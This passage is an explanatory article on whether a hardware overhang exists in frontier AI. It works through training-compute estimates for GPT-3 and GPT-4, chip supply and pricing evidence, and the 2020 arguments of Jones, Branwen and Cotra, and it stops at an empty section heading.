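# Whether a hardware overhang exists in frontier AI

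## What a hardware overhang is and how the gap is measured

A hardware overhang, or compute overhang, is the gap between the largest AI training run that existing hardware and money would allow and the largest one anyone has carried out. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips work continuously for weeks or months to produce one model, adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until it predicts its training data well. Developers have repeatedly found that more computation produces better models, so the size of the gap affects how fast AI can improve. A company could produce a much stronger model soon after deciding to spend more if the gap is wide, but would have to wait for more chips, electricity and money if it is narrow.

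The simplest measure of the gap is a ratio, the largest feasible run divided by the largest actual run. A ratio of 1 means there is no overhang. In 2020, some writers put the ratio at a hundred or more because they thought rich technology companies were hardly trying. By 2026, many observers thought shortages had closed most of the gap. Some of that difference reflects real change, and some comes from people using different quantities to calculate the ratio.

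An older sense of the term concerns running AI rather than training it. In *Hardware overhang*, a page from AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, an overhang exists if there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when somebody works out the software, so that many more systems soon follow the first. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, describes a variant in which a new algorithm suddenly uses existing machines far more efficiently. Both kinds of overhang depend on software that nobody has written yet, so they are harder to measure than the ratio of feasible to actual runs, which depends on machines, money and time that people can at least estimate.

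### The size of a training run

The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it. One FLOP is one such operation on decimal numbers, for instance a single multiplication, and a chip's speed is a number of FLOP per second. Four quantities multiply to give the total:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

The chips are AI accelerators, processors that do huge numbers of multiplications at once. Nvidia, the largest designer, sells GPUs, while Google designs TPUs and Amazon designs Trainium. A chip's peak speed is the figure on its specification sheet. No run reaches it, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another, repeating work or standing idle after a fault. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a run achieves. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) puts it at up to 40% for very large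 models on Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Faults make it hard to do much better. The paper estimates that even if each network link lasts five years on average, a new cluster of 100,000 H100s has so many links that the first failure comes after about 26 minutes.

The usual worked example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI never published the details, but unofficial accounts speak of 20,000 to 25,000 A100s, the chip before the H100, running for about three months. Take 22,500 chips, a peak speed of 0.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 40% utilisation and 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds:

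22,500 × (0.3 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Patel and Nishball give about 2.15 × 10²⁵, based on about 20,000 chips running for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, lists 2.1 × 10²⁵ and marks the figure as low-precision. All of these calculations probably rest on the same few leaks, so their agreement is less reassuring than if they were independent. Because the quantities are multiplied together, an error in any of them changes the total by the same proportion. With everything else unchanged, 20,000 chips gives 1.9 × 10²⁵ and 25,000 gives 2.3 × 10²⁵.

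Developers have little freedom to lengthen a training run. In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, Patel and Wong (2023) saw the cost of serving models to users as the bigger obstacle to scaling AI, but they said training itself was limited only by the need to finish a run soon enough for people to learn from it and change the design. If a lab trained a model for three years on the chips it has today, by the end a rival with newer chips could probably match the result in months. It therefore makes sense to fix the length of a feasible run at about three months and ask how many chips it could use.

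### What "feasible" can mean

The answer depends on whose money or chips one counts, and by what date.

The measurement starts with what one company could pay for. Patel and Wong wrote in July 2023 that the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars needed to train a model were trivial for the largest technology firms, which had wasted far more on other projects. Dividing a budget by the hourly rent of a chip gives the number of chip-hours it can buy. When Epoch AI estimated what OpenAI had spent on training one of its models, it used a range of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour, with about $2 as the industry norm. OpenAI reportedly spent a total of about $16 billion on rented computing in 2025. At $2 an hour, that would buy 8 billion chip-hours, enough to run about 3.7 million H100s for 90 days.

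This calculation is flawed because it assumes so many chips would be available for a single quarter. OpenAI mostly rents on contracts that last for years, and its actual stock was smaller. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is a unit for adding up different kinds of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines the total as a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, divided by that of an H100 and multiplied by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

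Pooling every AI chip in the world gives a much higher limit. Chip designers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks 12 to 16 million of them were running. No company could control them all, and they wouldn't work well together. Chips in a training run exchange data constantly, and Patel and Nishball point out that developers generally have to keep them on one site to make the links fast enough. The pooled figure is best read as a ceiling on how much any single developer could grow.

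New factories can increase the supply of AI chips, but only slowly. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the processor, or logic die, of almost every leading AI chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. TSMC then joins the two using CoWoS, the main form of advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. They could therefore still get more processors by outbidding phone makers, but the supply of memory and packaging for AI could grow only as fast as the plants did. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, states that a new chip factory takes two to four years, and sometimes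 longer.

Even so, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, Google's partner in making TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's entire stock nine months earlier. Anyone who counts future output as part of the overhang has to say how far ahead they are looking and who would get the chips. In a projection for 2030, Epoch AI calculated the largest training run that each bottleneck would allow after dividing the chips among several labs and setting some aside for inference. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, competes with training for the same chips.

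These limits give very different gaps for the same run. Suppose the largest run so far lasted 90 days and used 100,000 H100s, a cluster size several labs were racing to build in mid-2024. If the feasible run has the same length, number format and utilisation, the gap is the ratio of the two runs' chip counts.

| Limit on the run | H100-equivalents available for 90 days | Multiple of the 100,000-chip run |
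|---|---|---|
| A budget of $16 billion, at $2 per H100-hour | 3.7 million | 37 |
| OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 17 |
| All working AI chips at the end of 2025 | 12–16 million | 120–160 |
| All working AI chips a year later, if the stock triples | 36–48 million | 360–480 |

The tripling in the last row is roughly what happened in 2025 and what Epoch AI expected for 2026. Which row is most useful depends on the question. A lab's own chips are the relevant measure for judging whether it could surprise its rivals within a few months. The pooled total matters more for scenarios in which a government requisitions data centres or one developer buys out the others.

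The table also shows how a company can be short of chips while the world has slack. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. The five best-equipped labs together probably used less than half. The other chips were also in use, many of them to select posts and advertisements for users of Meta's and Google's services, serve cloud companies' customers, or run smaller developers' models. The hourly price of a GPU still rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause.

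Chips can move from one use to another if somebody pays enough. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which runs a competing AI lab, $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its larger neighbour, Colossus 2 (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). The deal greatly increased the size of the run Anthropic could carry out but did not change the pooled total.

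### Where measurements go wrong

Chips work faster on less precise numbers, so a change in precision alone can double the measured overhang. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the rule of thumb that halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. An H100 has a peak of about 1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers and about 2 × 10¹⁵ on 8-bit ones. Patel and Nishball calculate that a cluster of 100,000 H100s has 31.5 times the peak speed of the cluster used to train GPT-4, but they compare 8-bit operations on the new chips with 16-bit operations on the old. At the same precision, the new cluster is about 16 times as fast.

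A lab that trains in 8-bit numbers gets through more operations than one that trains in 16-bit, but not twice as many, because utilisation drops. Patel and Nishball put utilisation at up to 35% for 8-bit training and 40% for 16-bit, which leaves 8-bit with an advantage of about 1.75 times. H100-equivalents count 8-bit speed, so converting them into FLOP at that speed and then dividing by the compute of a 16-bit run inflates the gap. Peak speed also misses much of what makes a chip good at inference, which depends heavily on memory. Epoch AI's index of the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

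Another mistake is to compare an old training run with a new stock of chips. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month, or around 70 in the time GPT-4 took to train. Lee used 16-bit speeds throughout, so the arithmetic is fair. But the figure of 70 overstates any overhang, because GPT-4 was by then almost three years old and labs had trained much larger models. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 22 times GPT-4's training compute. Fairwater Atlanta could have done about three runs of that size in the same period, so developers had already put most of the seventyfold growth to use.

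The stock of working chips is also uncertain, because some chips that have been sold are not yet running. Nvidia and other sellers record revenue on delivery, often to a firm that assembles servers, and the chips may then sit in storage or wait for installation. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 16 million would be in operation if the delay is three months, and 12 million if it is six. There is little direct evidence on which is right. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of the year. But overheating racks delayed many of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months in early 2025. Using a single average delay can also mislead, because when sales are growing fast, the chips that are installed immediately make up a disproportionate share of the working stock.

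Most leading labs no longer publish how much computation their training runs use, so outsiders have to estimate it. One method infers it from test scores, because a model's performance roughly tracks the computation used to train it. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose training computation it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The other method estimates how many chips were used and for how long. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit precision, the low figures give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high figures give 5.7 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10²⁵, about half the lower figure, so the estimates for this well-known model span a factor of about nine.

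Estimates of a lab's own chips vary in quality as well. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that figure into an estimate of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents (90% interval). A separate calculation from OpenAI's spending gave nearly the same central figure. The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors. The estimate for Google DeepMind requires estimating Google's whole stock and then guessing the lab's share, and its interval runs from about 1 to 2.6 million.

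These errors compound. Someone would overstate the pooled gap about sevenfold if they used the wrong number format, counted every chip sold as already working when the true delay was six months, and took a run to be 2.2 times smaller than it was.

The last difficulty is interpreting the ratio, because the actual run in it is normally the final one, which produces the model a company releases. Denain and Wu, two researchers at Epoch AI, describe this run as only the last step in a long and expensive process. Before it begins, a lab uses computing power to run experiments at many scales, generate artificial training data, and train models it never releases. The computing power used for all of this, including the final run, is the lab's research compute. If a final run takes a tenth of a lab's chips, the other nine tenths were not necessarily spare, since the experiments may be the reason the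 final run was worth doing. The lab could divert those chips, but its decisions would be less well informed. Whether to count them as part of the overhang is partly a matter of definition, and estimates that do not say whether they include them are hard to compare.

### How to tell whether supply sets the limit

When a run falls short of the feasible maximum, outsiders cannot tell from the run alone whether the developer was unwilling to pay for more chips or unable to get them, but the chip market provides evidence. If buyers are merely reluctant, sellers have spare stock and deliver promptly, and rental prices fall as newer, faster chips arrive. If supply is the limit, one would expect rationing, rising prices and unfilled orders, and above all that offering more money would not speed up delivery.

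Prices are the easiest of these signs to check. Computing power has become cheaper for decades, and an ageing chip should lose value. But according to CNAS, by May 2026 an H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier, which is hard to explain if buyers were holding back. The richest lab can still outbid the others and assemble a larger training run, however, so a rising price is good evidence of scarcity across the industry but weaker evidence of a limit on the largest run.

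Rationing suggests that the labs themselves are short of chips. CNAS cites Anthropic's decision to tighten usage limits on its models at peak hours. A company that turns away paying customers would presumably use more chips if it had them, and each chip it moves to inference is one fewer for training.

Unfilled orders are harder to interpret because customers who fear a shortage sometimes order more than they need. After the Covid-19 pandemic, buyers of ordinary chips booked the same supply twice, manufacturers expanded to meet the orders, and much of the demand then failed to appear. Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked TSMC for more manufacturing capacity and did not get it, which suggests a shortage, but they may have asked for more than they would use. TSMC's chief executive has cited the worry that AI demand may not be real as a reason for building carefully.

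The strongest sign that supply limits a buyer is that paying more does not get it capacity sooner. CNAS reports that long contracts tie up much of the production of processors and memory, so additional capacity is unavailable at any price, and new factories take years to build no matter how much a buyer pays. Much of CNAS's other evidence consists of statements by executives of AI and chip companies, which deserve less weight than prices and delivery times because the executives have an interest in advertising demand for their products.

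Even together, these signs would show only that the total number of chips could not grow faster, not how large a single run could be. A lab with 1.7 million H100-equivalents, all in use, could still put all of them on one model for three months if it were willing to halt its experiments and stop serving customers. To show that supply limits the largest run, one would also need to know that the lab had already given the run all the chips it could reasonably take from other work, and that it would have made the run bigger if it had more chips.

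## The 2020 argument that technology giants were underspending

The case for a large overhang grew out of research at OpenAI. In May 2018 the lab published an analysis, commonly known by its original title, "AI and Compute", of the training runs behind well-known AI results. A later version, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, found that the computation in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or roughly tenfold growth each year. Faster chips explained part of the rise, but the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Even so, the hardware behind the largest runs of 2018 had cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy. The world was spending about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, so OpenAI concluded that absolute limits were far away.

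Two years later there was a better reason to keep paying. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), changes with the compute used to train it. Over about eight orders of magnitude, they found a simple power law, where C is training compute and C₀ is a constant:

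loss = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Ten times more compute cuts the loss by about 11%, a hundred times more by 21%, and a thousand times more by 29%. These reductions are small for such large increases, but a company could predict them before spending the money.

In May 2020, OpenAI tested the law on a much bigger model, GPT-3. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

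6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists almost the same total, 3.14 × 10²³. The loss kept close to the power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute. GPT-3 could also do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, and did them much better than smaller models.

### Jones's calculation

In July 2020 Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher, asked on LessWrong, *Are we in an AI overhang?*, and answered that we probably were. GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in computing, and he guessed another $10 million in salaries. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital expenditure, such as data centres, for a total of $120 billion, which Jones rounded down to $100 billion. With budgets that large, he argued, spending $1 billion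 on a model a hundred times larger was entirely plausible. Investors were already putting $2 billion at a time into Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless cars, whose product was much further from the market.

Jones thought the only thing missing was for executives to stop treating language models as blue-sky research and start asking how soon they would make a profit. He estimated that there was room for growth of 100 to 1,000 times in the very near term. He also expected GPT-3 to prompt projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies within months. Nine months later, he described this forecast as "shrill".

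The $5 million figure probably goes back to Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a blog post from Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, the chip before the A100. Li assumed that each V100 did 28 trillion operations per second and rented for $1.50 an hour:

(3.14 × 10²³) ÷ (2.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.12 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 355 chip-years

355 × 8,760 hours × $1.50 ≈ $4.7 million

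Jones calculated the price of computing differently, by assuming that a V100 costs $10,000, runs at 30 trillion operations per second and loses all its value in a year. This comes to about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, a unit equal to 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so his method gives a cost of $3.6 million. The difference from $5 million hardly affects the argument.

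The speed of the chip matters more. Li's figure of 28 trillion operations per second is the V100's peak without its tensor cores, the circuits designed for the matrix multiplications that dominate AI training. Li puts the theoretical peak with them at 112 trillion, so the estimate in effect assumes 25% utilisation. At 40%, the same run would take 222 chip-years and cost $2.9 million. Jones also considered a far cheaper option, a $1,000 consumer graphics card with a peak of 125 trillion operations per second. This lowered the price to about $25 per petaflop/s-day and the cost of training GPT-3 to about $91,000. He treated that as a lower bound because he suspected that other bottlenecks would keep anyone from reaching it. The two prices differ by a factor of 40, and so does the size of the overhang in his calculation.

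The whole argument fits in one formula:

feasible multiple of GPT-3 = annual budget × share spent on one run ÷ cost of GPT-3

A budget of $100 billion, a share of 1% and a cost of $5 million give a ratio of 200. The budget is the least uncertain input, because no plausible correction to it would change the result by more than a factor of two or three. The share is a guess about what executives would approve, and could range from almost nothing to several per cent.

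Combining three companies' budgets also makes the runs look more affordable than they were, because each company would train its own model. For one company spending $40 billion a year on research and investment, a hundredfold run costing $500 million would take 1.25% of that budget, and a thousandfold run costing $5 billion would take 12.5%. Jones gave a lower price for the larger run, $1 billion for a model needing one zettaflop/s-day. But that is a million petaflop/s-days, only about 275 times the computing used for GPT-3. At his price of $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, a thousandfold run would cost $3.6 billion. One company could easily afford a hundredfold run, but a thousandfold run would have required either much cheaper computing or an extraordinary financial commitment.

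### Limits other than money

Jones then considered what might stop a company that was willing to pay. The most serious possible obstacle was a conflict within the scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues had one formula for how loss falls with compute and another for how it falls with data. Their recipe for efficient training put most of any extra compute into a larger model and little into more text. If a developer follows that recipe far enough, the first formula predicts a lower loss than the second allows, so at least one of them must fail. The curves cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 had already used more than a third of that, and a run with a hundred times GPT-3's compute would use 36 times the compute at the crossing point.

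Kaplan and colleagues warned that the crossing point could be ten times higher or lower. Jones wondered if its position reflected their use of passages only 1,024 tokens long, and whether longer passages would move it. One commenter on his post argued that GPT-3 was nearly at the limit, which would make data the constraint. In reply, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, put the crossing point anywhere from 10⁴ to 10⁶ petaflop/s-days and pointed out that GPT-3 was still exactly on the curve. The top of Branwen's range is ten times higher than the top of Kaplan's, and would leave room for a run with 100 times GPT-3's compute (3.6 × 10⁵ petaflop/s-days) but not 1,000 times.

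Developers later avoided the contradiction by abandoning the recipe and training smaller models on more text. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists Chinchilla, which Google's AI lab DeepMind released in 2022, as having fewer than half of GPT-3's parameters but using 1.8 times its compute and 4.5 times its training tokens. In 2020 nobody could be sure that this approach would work, so a cautious executive could reasonably doubt that a training run a hundred times larger would be worth the money.

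More text was therefore essential. Jones assumed that data should grow with the square root of compute, so a run with a thousand times the compute would need about 10 trillion tokens. He did not expect a shortage, because the world's 130 million books alone contain more than 10 trillion words. But he was counting all existing books, and a lab can train only on text it can obtain in digital form. The filtered web pages available for GPT-3 came to 410 billion tokens. The square-root rule gives about 32 trillion tokens, roughly three times Jones's figure, if it starts from Chinchilla's proportions instead of GPT-3's.

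The difficulty of connecting the chips was harder to judge. Jones contrasted a network of 500 V100s with one of 500,000 and said he did not know enough about distributed training to tell how serious the problem was. OpenAI already had to split GPT-3 among many chips. Li calculated that its parameters take up 700 gigabytes in standard precision, while the largest GPU memory was 48 gigabytes. The scaling laws were somewhat encouraging. Kaplan and colleagues found that the number of training steps that must happen one after another barely rises with compute, so extra chips can mostly work in parallel. But this result concerns the mathematics of training and gives little indication of whether half a million chips can exchange data fast enough or keep running without faults.

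GPT-3 could also take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. In the standard design, the computation needed to process a passage grows with the square of its length, so reading a whole novel would take an enormous amount. Jones knew of many possible solutions but doubted that researchers would settle on one within months.

Jones was less worried about profits. Competition between companies with similar models could drive the price towards the cost of running them, and patents would not protect a trained model as they protect a drug. But he thought there were enough human-run processes to replace that the first companies would still do well.

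He was not worried about the cost of inference either. Using figures from the GPT-3 paper, he estimated that a dollar bought 500 pages of output, and that a model a thousand times larger would cost $2 a page. That price is probably too high for a model trained with a thousand times the compute. The cost of producing a token depends mainly on the number of parameters, and under Kaplan's recipe a thousandfold increase in compute makes the model only about 155 times larger. At that size, a page would cost around 30 cents.

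### Whether Nvidia could have supplied the chips

Hardware supply was the limit most relevant to the overhang. Jones estimated that GPT-3 used about 500 chip-years, or $5 million worth of V100s running for a year, which he put at about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales. He conceded that projects 100 times larger at several companies could use up the supply, and that Nvidia would struggle to raise production within months.

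Nvidia (2020) reported data-centre revenue of $1.14 billion for the quarter that ended in April 2020, the latest results available to Jones. Five million dollars is 0.44% of that, less than half of Jones's 1%, but a year is a long time for a training run. To finish in 90 days at Li's speed, OpenAI would have needed about 1,440 V100s, worth $14 million at Jones's price, or 1.3% of the quarter's revenue. Jones's 1% is therefore about right for a run of normal length.

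The table scales up the same calculation and adds the A100, which Nvidia had just begun to sell, assuming the same peak speed and 40% utilisation as in the GPT-4 calculation. Revenue shares for both chips assume a price of $10,000 per chip and quarterly revenue of $1.14 billion.

| Run lasting 90 days | V100s needed | Quarters of Nvidia's data-centre revenue | A100s needed | Quarters of Nvidia's data-centre revenue |
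|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1,440 | 0.013 | 340 | 0.003 |
| 100 times GPT-3 | 144,000 | 1.3 | 34,000 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 times GPT-3 | 1.44 million | 13 | 340,000 | 3 |

One company could probably have collected enough chips for a hundredfold run, especially if it bought A100s. Three companies attempting it at once would have needed nearly a quarter's worth of Nvidia's data-centre sales with A100s, or almost a year's worth with V100s. A thousandfold run would have taken nine months of those sales on the favourable assumptions and more than three years on the others, so the technology giants could not have bought enough chips for one in 2020, whatever their budgets.

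The real strain would have been somewhat worse, because not all of that revenue came from chips suitable for training. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2020) reported that data-centre revenue rose 54% in the following quarter, to $1.75 billion. Most of the increase came from Mellanox, a networking-equipment maker that Nvidia had just bought, which contributed 14% of the company's total revenue of $3.87 billion, or about $540 million. Without Mellanox, data-centre revenue would have grown by only about 6%. The A100 estimates are also generous, because they assume 40% utilisation, well above what Li's figure implies for the V100.

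However, CRN's *Nvidia Data Center Sales Soar As Hyperscalers Adopt A100 GPU* reported strong demand for the new chip from hyperscalers, the companies that build and rent out very large data centres. Many of the scarce chips were therefore already going to the firms Jones had in mind, which could have moved them to a large training run without placing a new order. Nvidia's output was a weak constraint on Google in particular, because Google also had its own TPUs, which are not counted in Nvidia's sales.

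The market has since grown so much that these orders look small. Nvidia's data-centre sales were $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026, about 50 times as much as in the summer of 2020. The $1.4 billion that would have paid for 144,000 V100s was more than Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales when Jones wrote, and would be less than 2% of them now.

Jones thought limits on production, networking and the length of text a model could read might take longer than months to overcome. These concessions fit badly with his forecast that hundredfold projects would appear within months. They are weaker evidence against his claim that the gap existed, since a company can have the means to complete a project long before it does so.

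### Branwen's explanation and its critics

Jones had shown that the largest companies could afford a much bigger model, but not why they had not built one. Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay he first wrote in 2020, that they did not believe it would work. His hypothesis was that intelligence emerges when developers train simple neural networks on enough data with enough compute, without elaborate new designs. He thought that models with trillions of parameters were already affordable, at perhaps $10 million to $100 million each, and that the limiting factor was "less hardware than human".

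Branwen thought Google's two AI groups underspent for different reasons. He considered Google Brain too practical to spend heavily on a speculative idea, and thought it studied larger models mainly where it expected to use them in products such as Google Translate. DeepMind had long-term ambitions, but in his account it expected to reach human-level AI by reproducing the brain's functions one at a time. It would scale up a method that had already solved a hard problem, as it did with its Go-playing programs, but would not bet the company on scale itself. OpenAI had less money and fewer researchers, so it had more to gain from a bold bet on an idea its rivals rejected.

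One commenter objected to Jones's post, writing that "Google/DeepMind aren't stupid". Google had invented the transformer, the type of network on which GPT-3 is based, and might already have trained such a model and kept quiet about it for commercial or safety reasons. There might also be technical obstacles to large jumps in size, so that a lab has to train a model with 100 billion parameters before it can learn how to train one with a trillion.

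Another commenter doubted that Google had much use for GPT-3, arguing that it probably cost far more to run than the software that suggested text in Gmail, with little extra benefit, and that few people at the company could approve spending $15 million. A third asked if Google might simply be right that more scale wasn't worth the money yet. Jones put the chance of that at 30% or more, but said it would be foolish not to bet $1 billion on the other 70%, because the winner would be first to market with a trillion-dollar technology. Jones's argument depends on the first company keeping much of the gain. If commoditisation worked as Jones had described, rivals could soon copy the result, and it would make more sense to wait for somebody else to take the risk.

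The evidence supports Branwen's claim that Google had enough hardware for a model of GPT-3's size. By OpenAI's estimate, DeepMind used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days to train AlphaGo Zero in 2017, half as much as GPT-3 needed three years later. In late October 2020, five months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Branwen observed that no other model had come near it or even passed the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG. He was counting only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. This excluded Google's larger GShard model, which had 600 billion parameters but used only a small part of them at a time. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), a LessWrong post, estimates GShard's training compute at 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of GPT-3's.

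But sensible commercial doubts or secret training at Google could also explain the absence of large models. Five months was a short time to plan, fund, train and publish a model on that scale, so the October count was weak evidence. About two years after GPT-3, Branwen wrote that both Google groups had moved strongly towards scaling since May 2020. This suggests that doubts about scaling had been part of the obstacle, but those doubts may have been reasonable before GPT-3's success provided new evidence.

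OpenAI believed in scaling but was short of money. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* discloses that a software bug left some test questions in the training data, and that OpenAI could not retrain the model because of the cost. A few million dollars was a constraint for the lab most committed to scaling, while companies with thousands of times as much to spend were not trying to scale. OpenAI had already created a profit-making subsidiary to raise more from investors.

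### Cotra's slower spending path

Other forecasters thought companies would raise their spending over several years instead of in a single jump. In September 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. It estimated when somebody could afford to train "transformative" AI, a system with effects comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Cotra based several guesses at the compute required on biological quantities, such as the amount of processing in a human brain. She also had to estimate how much a developer would be willing to pay. Her central assumption was that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this figure would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

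Cotra's forecast of $1 billion in 2025 requires spending to grow 200-fold in five years from GPT-3's $5 million, or about 2.9-fold a year. Growth then slows to about 1.4-fold a year, with spending reaching $2 billion in 2027 and $32 billion in 2035. Jones thought a company could reasonably spend $1 billion straight away. The two agreed fairly closely on how much a rich company could afford, but differed by several years on when one would spend it.

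Tenfold annual growth, as in OpenAI's 2018 analysis, would have reached Cotra's figure much sooner. Jones cited that trend, using OpenAI's original doubling time of 3.5 months (quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*), and attributed most of it to rising investment. But growth had already slowed. According to *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, the compute of the largest runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. To return to the trend in 2021, a developer would have needed a run about a hundred times the size of GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. That is close to the project Jones had in mind, so his jump would only have restored the old rate of growth.

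Cotra and Jones also set different long-term ceilings. Cotra capped spending at 1% of American GDP, which was a little over $200 billion in 2020. If the economy grows by 3% a year, her path reaches that limit in the early 2040s. Jones thought spending on a single model might in principle reach $1 trillion, and compared this with the share of national income that the United States spent on the Apollo programme. He did not think ordinary investors could supply that much, and expected it only if a thousandfold successor to GPT-3 had already proved better than people at a wide range of work, or if governments took over the funding.

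## Why the hundredfold jump took until GPT-4

Jones expected projects a hundred times the size of GPT-3 within months. The first run to come near that size was GPT-4, which OpenAI released almost three years after GPT-3. Unofficial figures put its compute at 67 times GPT-3's. In Epoch AI's table of the largest runs, the first to exceed a hundred times GPT-3's compute is Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, in December 2023, at about 160 times.

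| Model | Developer | Announced | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 1 | 10,000 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 2.7 | 4,480 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 5.5–6.3 × 10²³ | 1.7–2.0 | 4,096 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 | 6,144 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 67 | 25,000 |

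The two figures for Gopher differ mainly in what they count. The lower one, from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, follows from the model's size and the amount of training text. The higher one, from *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), also counts the work of recalculating intermediate results that the chips had no room to store.

The delay looks longer than it was when measured by announcement dates. Rae and colleagues trained Gopher in November and December 2020, about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, and DeepMind published the result a year later. The commenter who suggested to Jones that Google might be training such models privately was therefore partly right, at least by the end of 2020. But the model DeepMind kept private was only about twice the size of GPT-3, far short of a hundredfold jump.

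PaLM used 8 times GPT-3's compute 22 months later, and GPT-4 used 8 times PaLM's 11 months after that. Over the whole period, the compute used in the largest training run grew about 4.5-fold a year, so a hundredfold increase takes three years. This looks more like fast, steady growth than the sudden jump Jones had feared.

A larger cluster accounts for surprisingly little of the increase. If OpenAI used all the chips that Epoch AI lists, GPT-4 had only 2.5 times as many as GPT-3. Each A100 did about 4.3 times as much useful work per second as the V100s in Li's cost estimate, and the run lasted about six times as long:

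2.5 × 4.3 × 6.2 ≈ 67

On these figures, GPT-3 took only about 13 days to train. Running the same 10,000 V100s for 90 days would have given OpenAI a model trained with seven times GPT-3's compute, nearly as much as PaLM used. At Li's rental price, that run would have cost a little over $30 million. This is good evidence that an overhang existed in 2020, though only a sevenfold one. The weak point is the figure of 10,000, which may describe the whole machine rather than the part OpenAI used.

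### Jones's second thoughts

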